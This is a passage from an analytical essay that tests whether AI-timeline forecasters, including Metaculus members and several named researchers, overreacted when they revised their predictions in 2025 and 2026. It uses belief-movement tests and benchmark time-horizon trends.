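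The test also can't show whether the members were wrong to become more pessimistic in 2025 or to become more optimistic in 2026. Almost all of the excess (0.026 out of 0.032) comes from the return to 51%, but only because the first move started close to 50%, where *2p* − 1 is nearly zero and the test has no power.

Changes in membership and errors in the fitted curves add to the measured movement. About four of the 13 points lost by October also came from the passage of time alone. That part of the drop was rational, but the same effect makes the later rise more surprising, because on its own it would have lowered the probability from 39% to about 36% or 37%.

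Greenblatt's probabilities avoid some of these problems because he is one person and published them himself. His chance of fully automated AI R&D by the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and then to 26%. Movement was 0.022, while uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. This is the same pattern as on Metaculus, on a similar scale, but it isn't independent evidence because he and the Metaculus members were reacting to the same models. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the standard version of their test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take over 100 forecasts like his.

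The medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland can't be tested this way. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any series of expected values can come from a rational forecaster if some extreme outcomes are possible. The same problem seems to affect median dates, because they have no natural scale. One can only look at the direction of each move. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight, and moves to later dates become more likely as time passes without AGI. If anything, the run suggests he reacted too slowly rather than too strongly.

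### Were the revisions reasonable at the time?

In the forecasters' defence, they could only use the evidence they had, and Greenblatt's case supports this quite well. Even the 135-day doubling time he had estimated for 2025 would have implied a time horizon of only about 9 hours by February 2026. The 89-day trend would have implied nearly 15 hours, but it came from METR's revised suite, released in January. He could hardly have known that the old suite made recent progress look slower than the new one would.

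Lifland's changes are defensible for a different reason, since he was mostly correcting errors in his own models.

The defence works less well for the crowd. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) uses experiments and market data to show that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most news about AI timelines is weak evidence, because a single model can be unusually good or bad for reasons that don't last. The Metaculus median moved by 13 months in the six weeks after GPT-5 and by 18 months in the six weeks after o3. GPT-5's horizon was only slightly above the long-term trend, so it is hard to see why it should have moved the median by a year.

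Still, the mistake looks larger in years than in probability. By October, the probability on the strong question had fallen about nine percentage points more than the passage of time would explain, and Greenblatt's had fallen ten. Errors of that size are small compared with the disagreement between well-informed people. Most likely, forecasters overreacted somewhat in both directions, but their stated uncertainty was wide enough to cover the difference. The short-run record also suggests they were better at predicting benchmark scores than at judging the practical value of those scores.

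Some of the dispute will remain unresolved even after the forecast dates pass. If governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, which assume no such slowdown. Greenblatt's forecast will resolve at the start of 2029, but that single outcome won't settle whether 15% or his earlier 25% was the right probability to hold in August 2025. If AI R&D isn't fully automated by the start of 2029, that outcome will have been 1.13 times as likely under the 15% forecast as under the 25% one. If it is, the outcome will have been 1.67 times as likely under the 25% forecast as under the 15% one.
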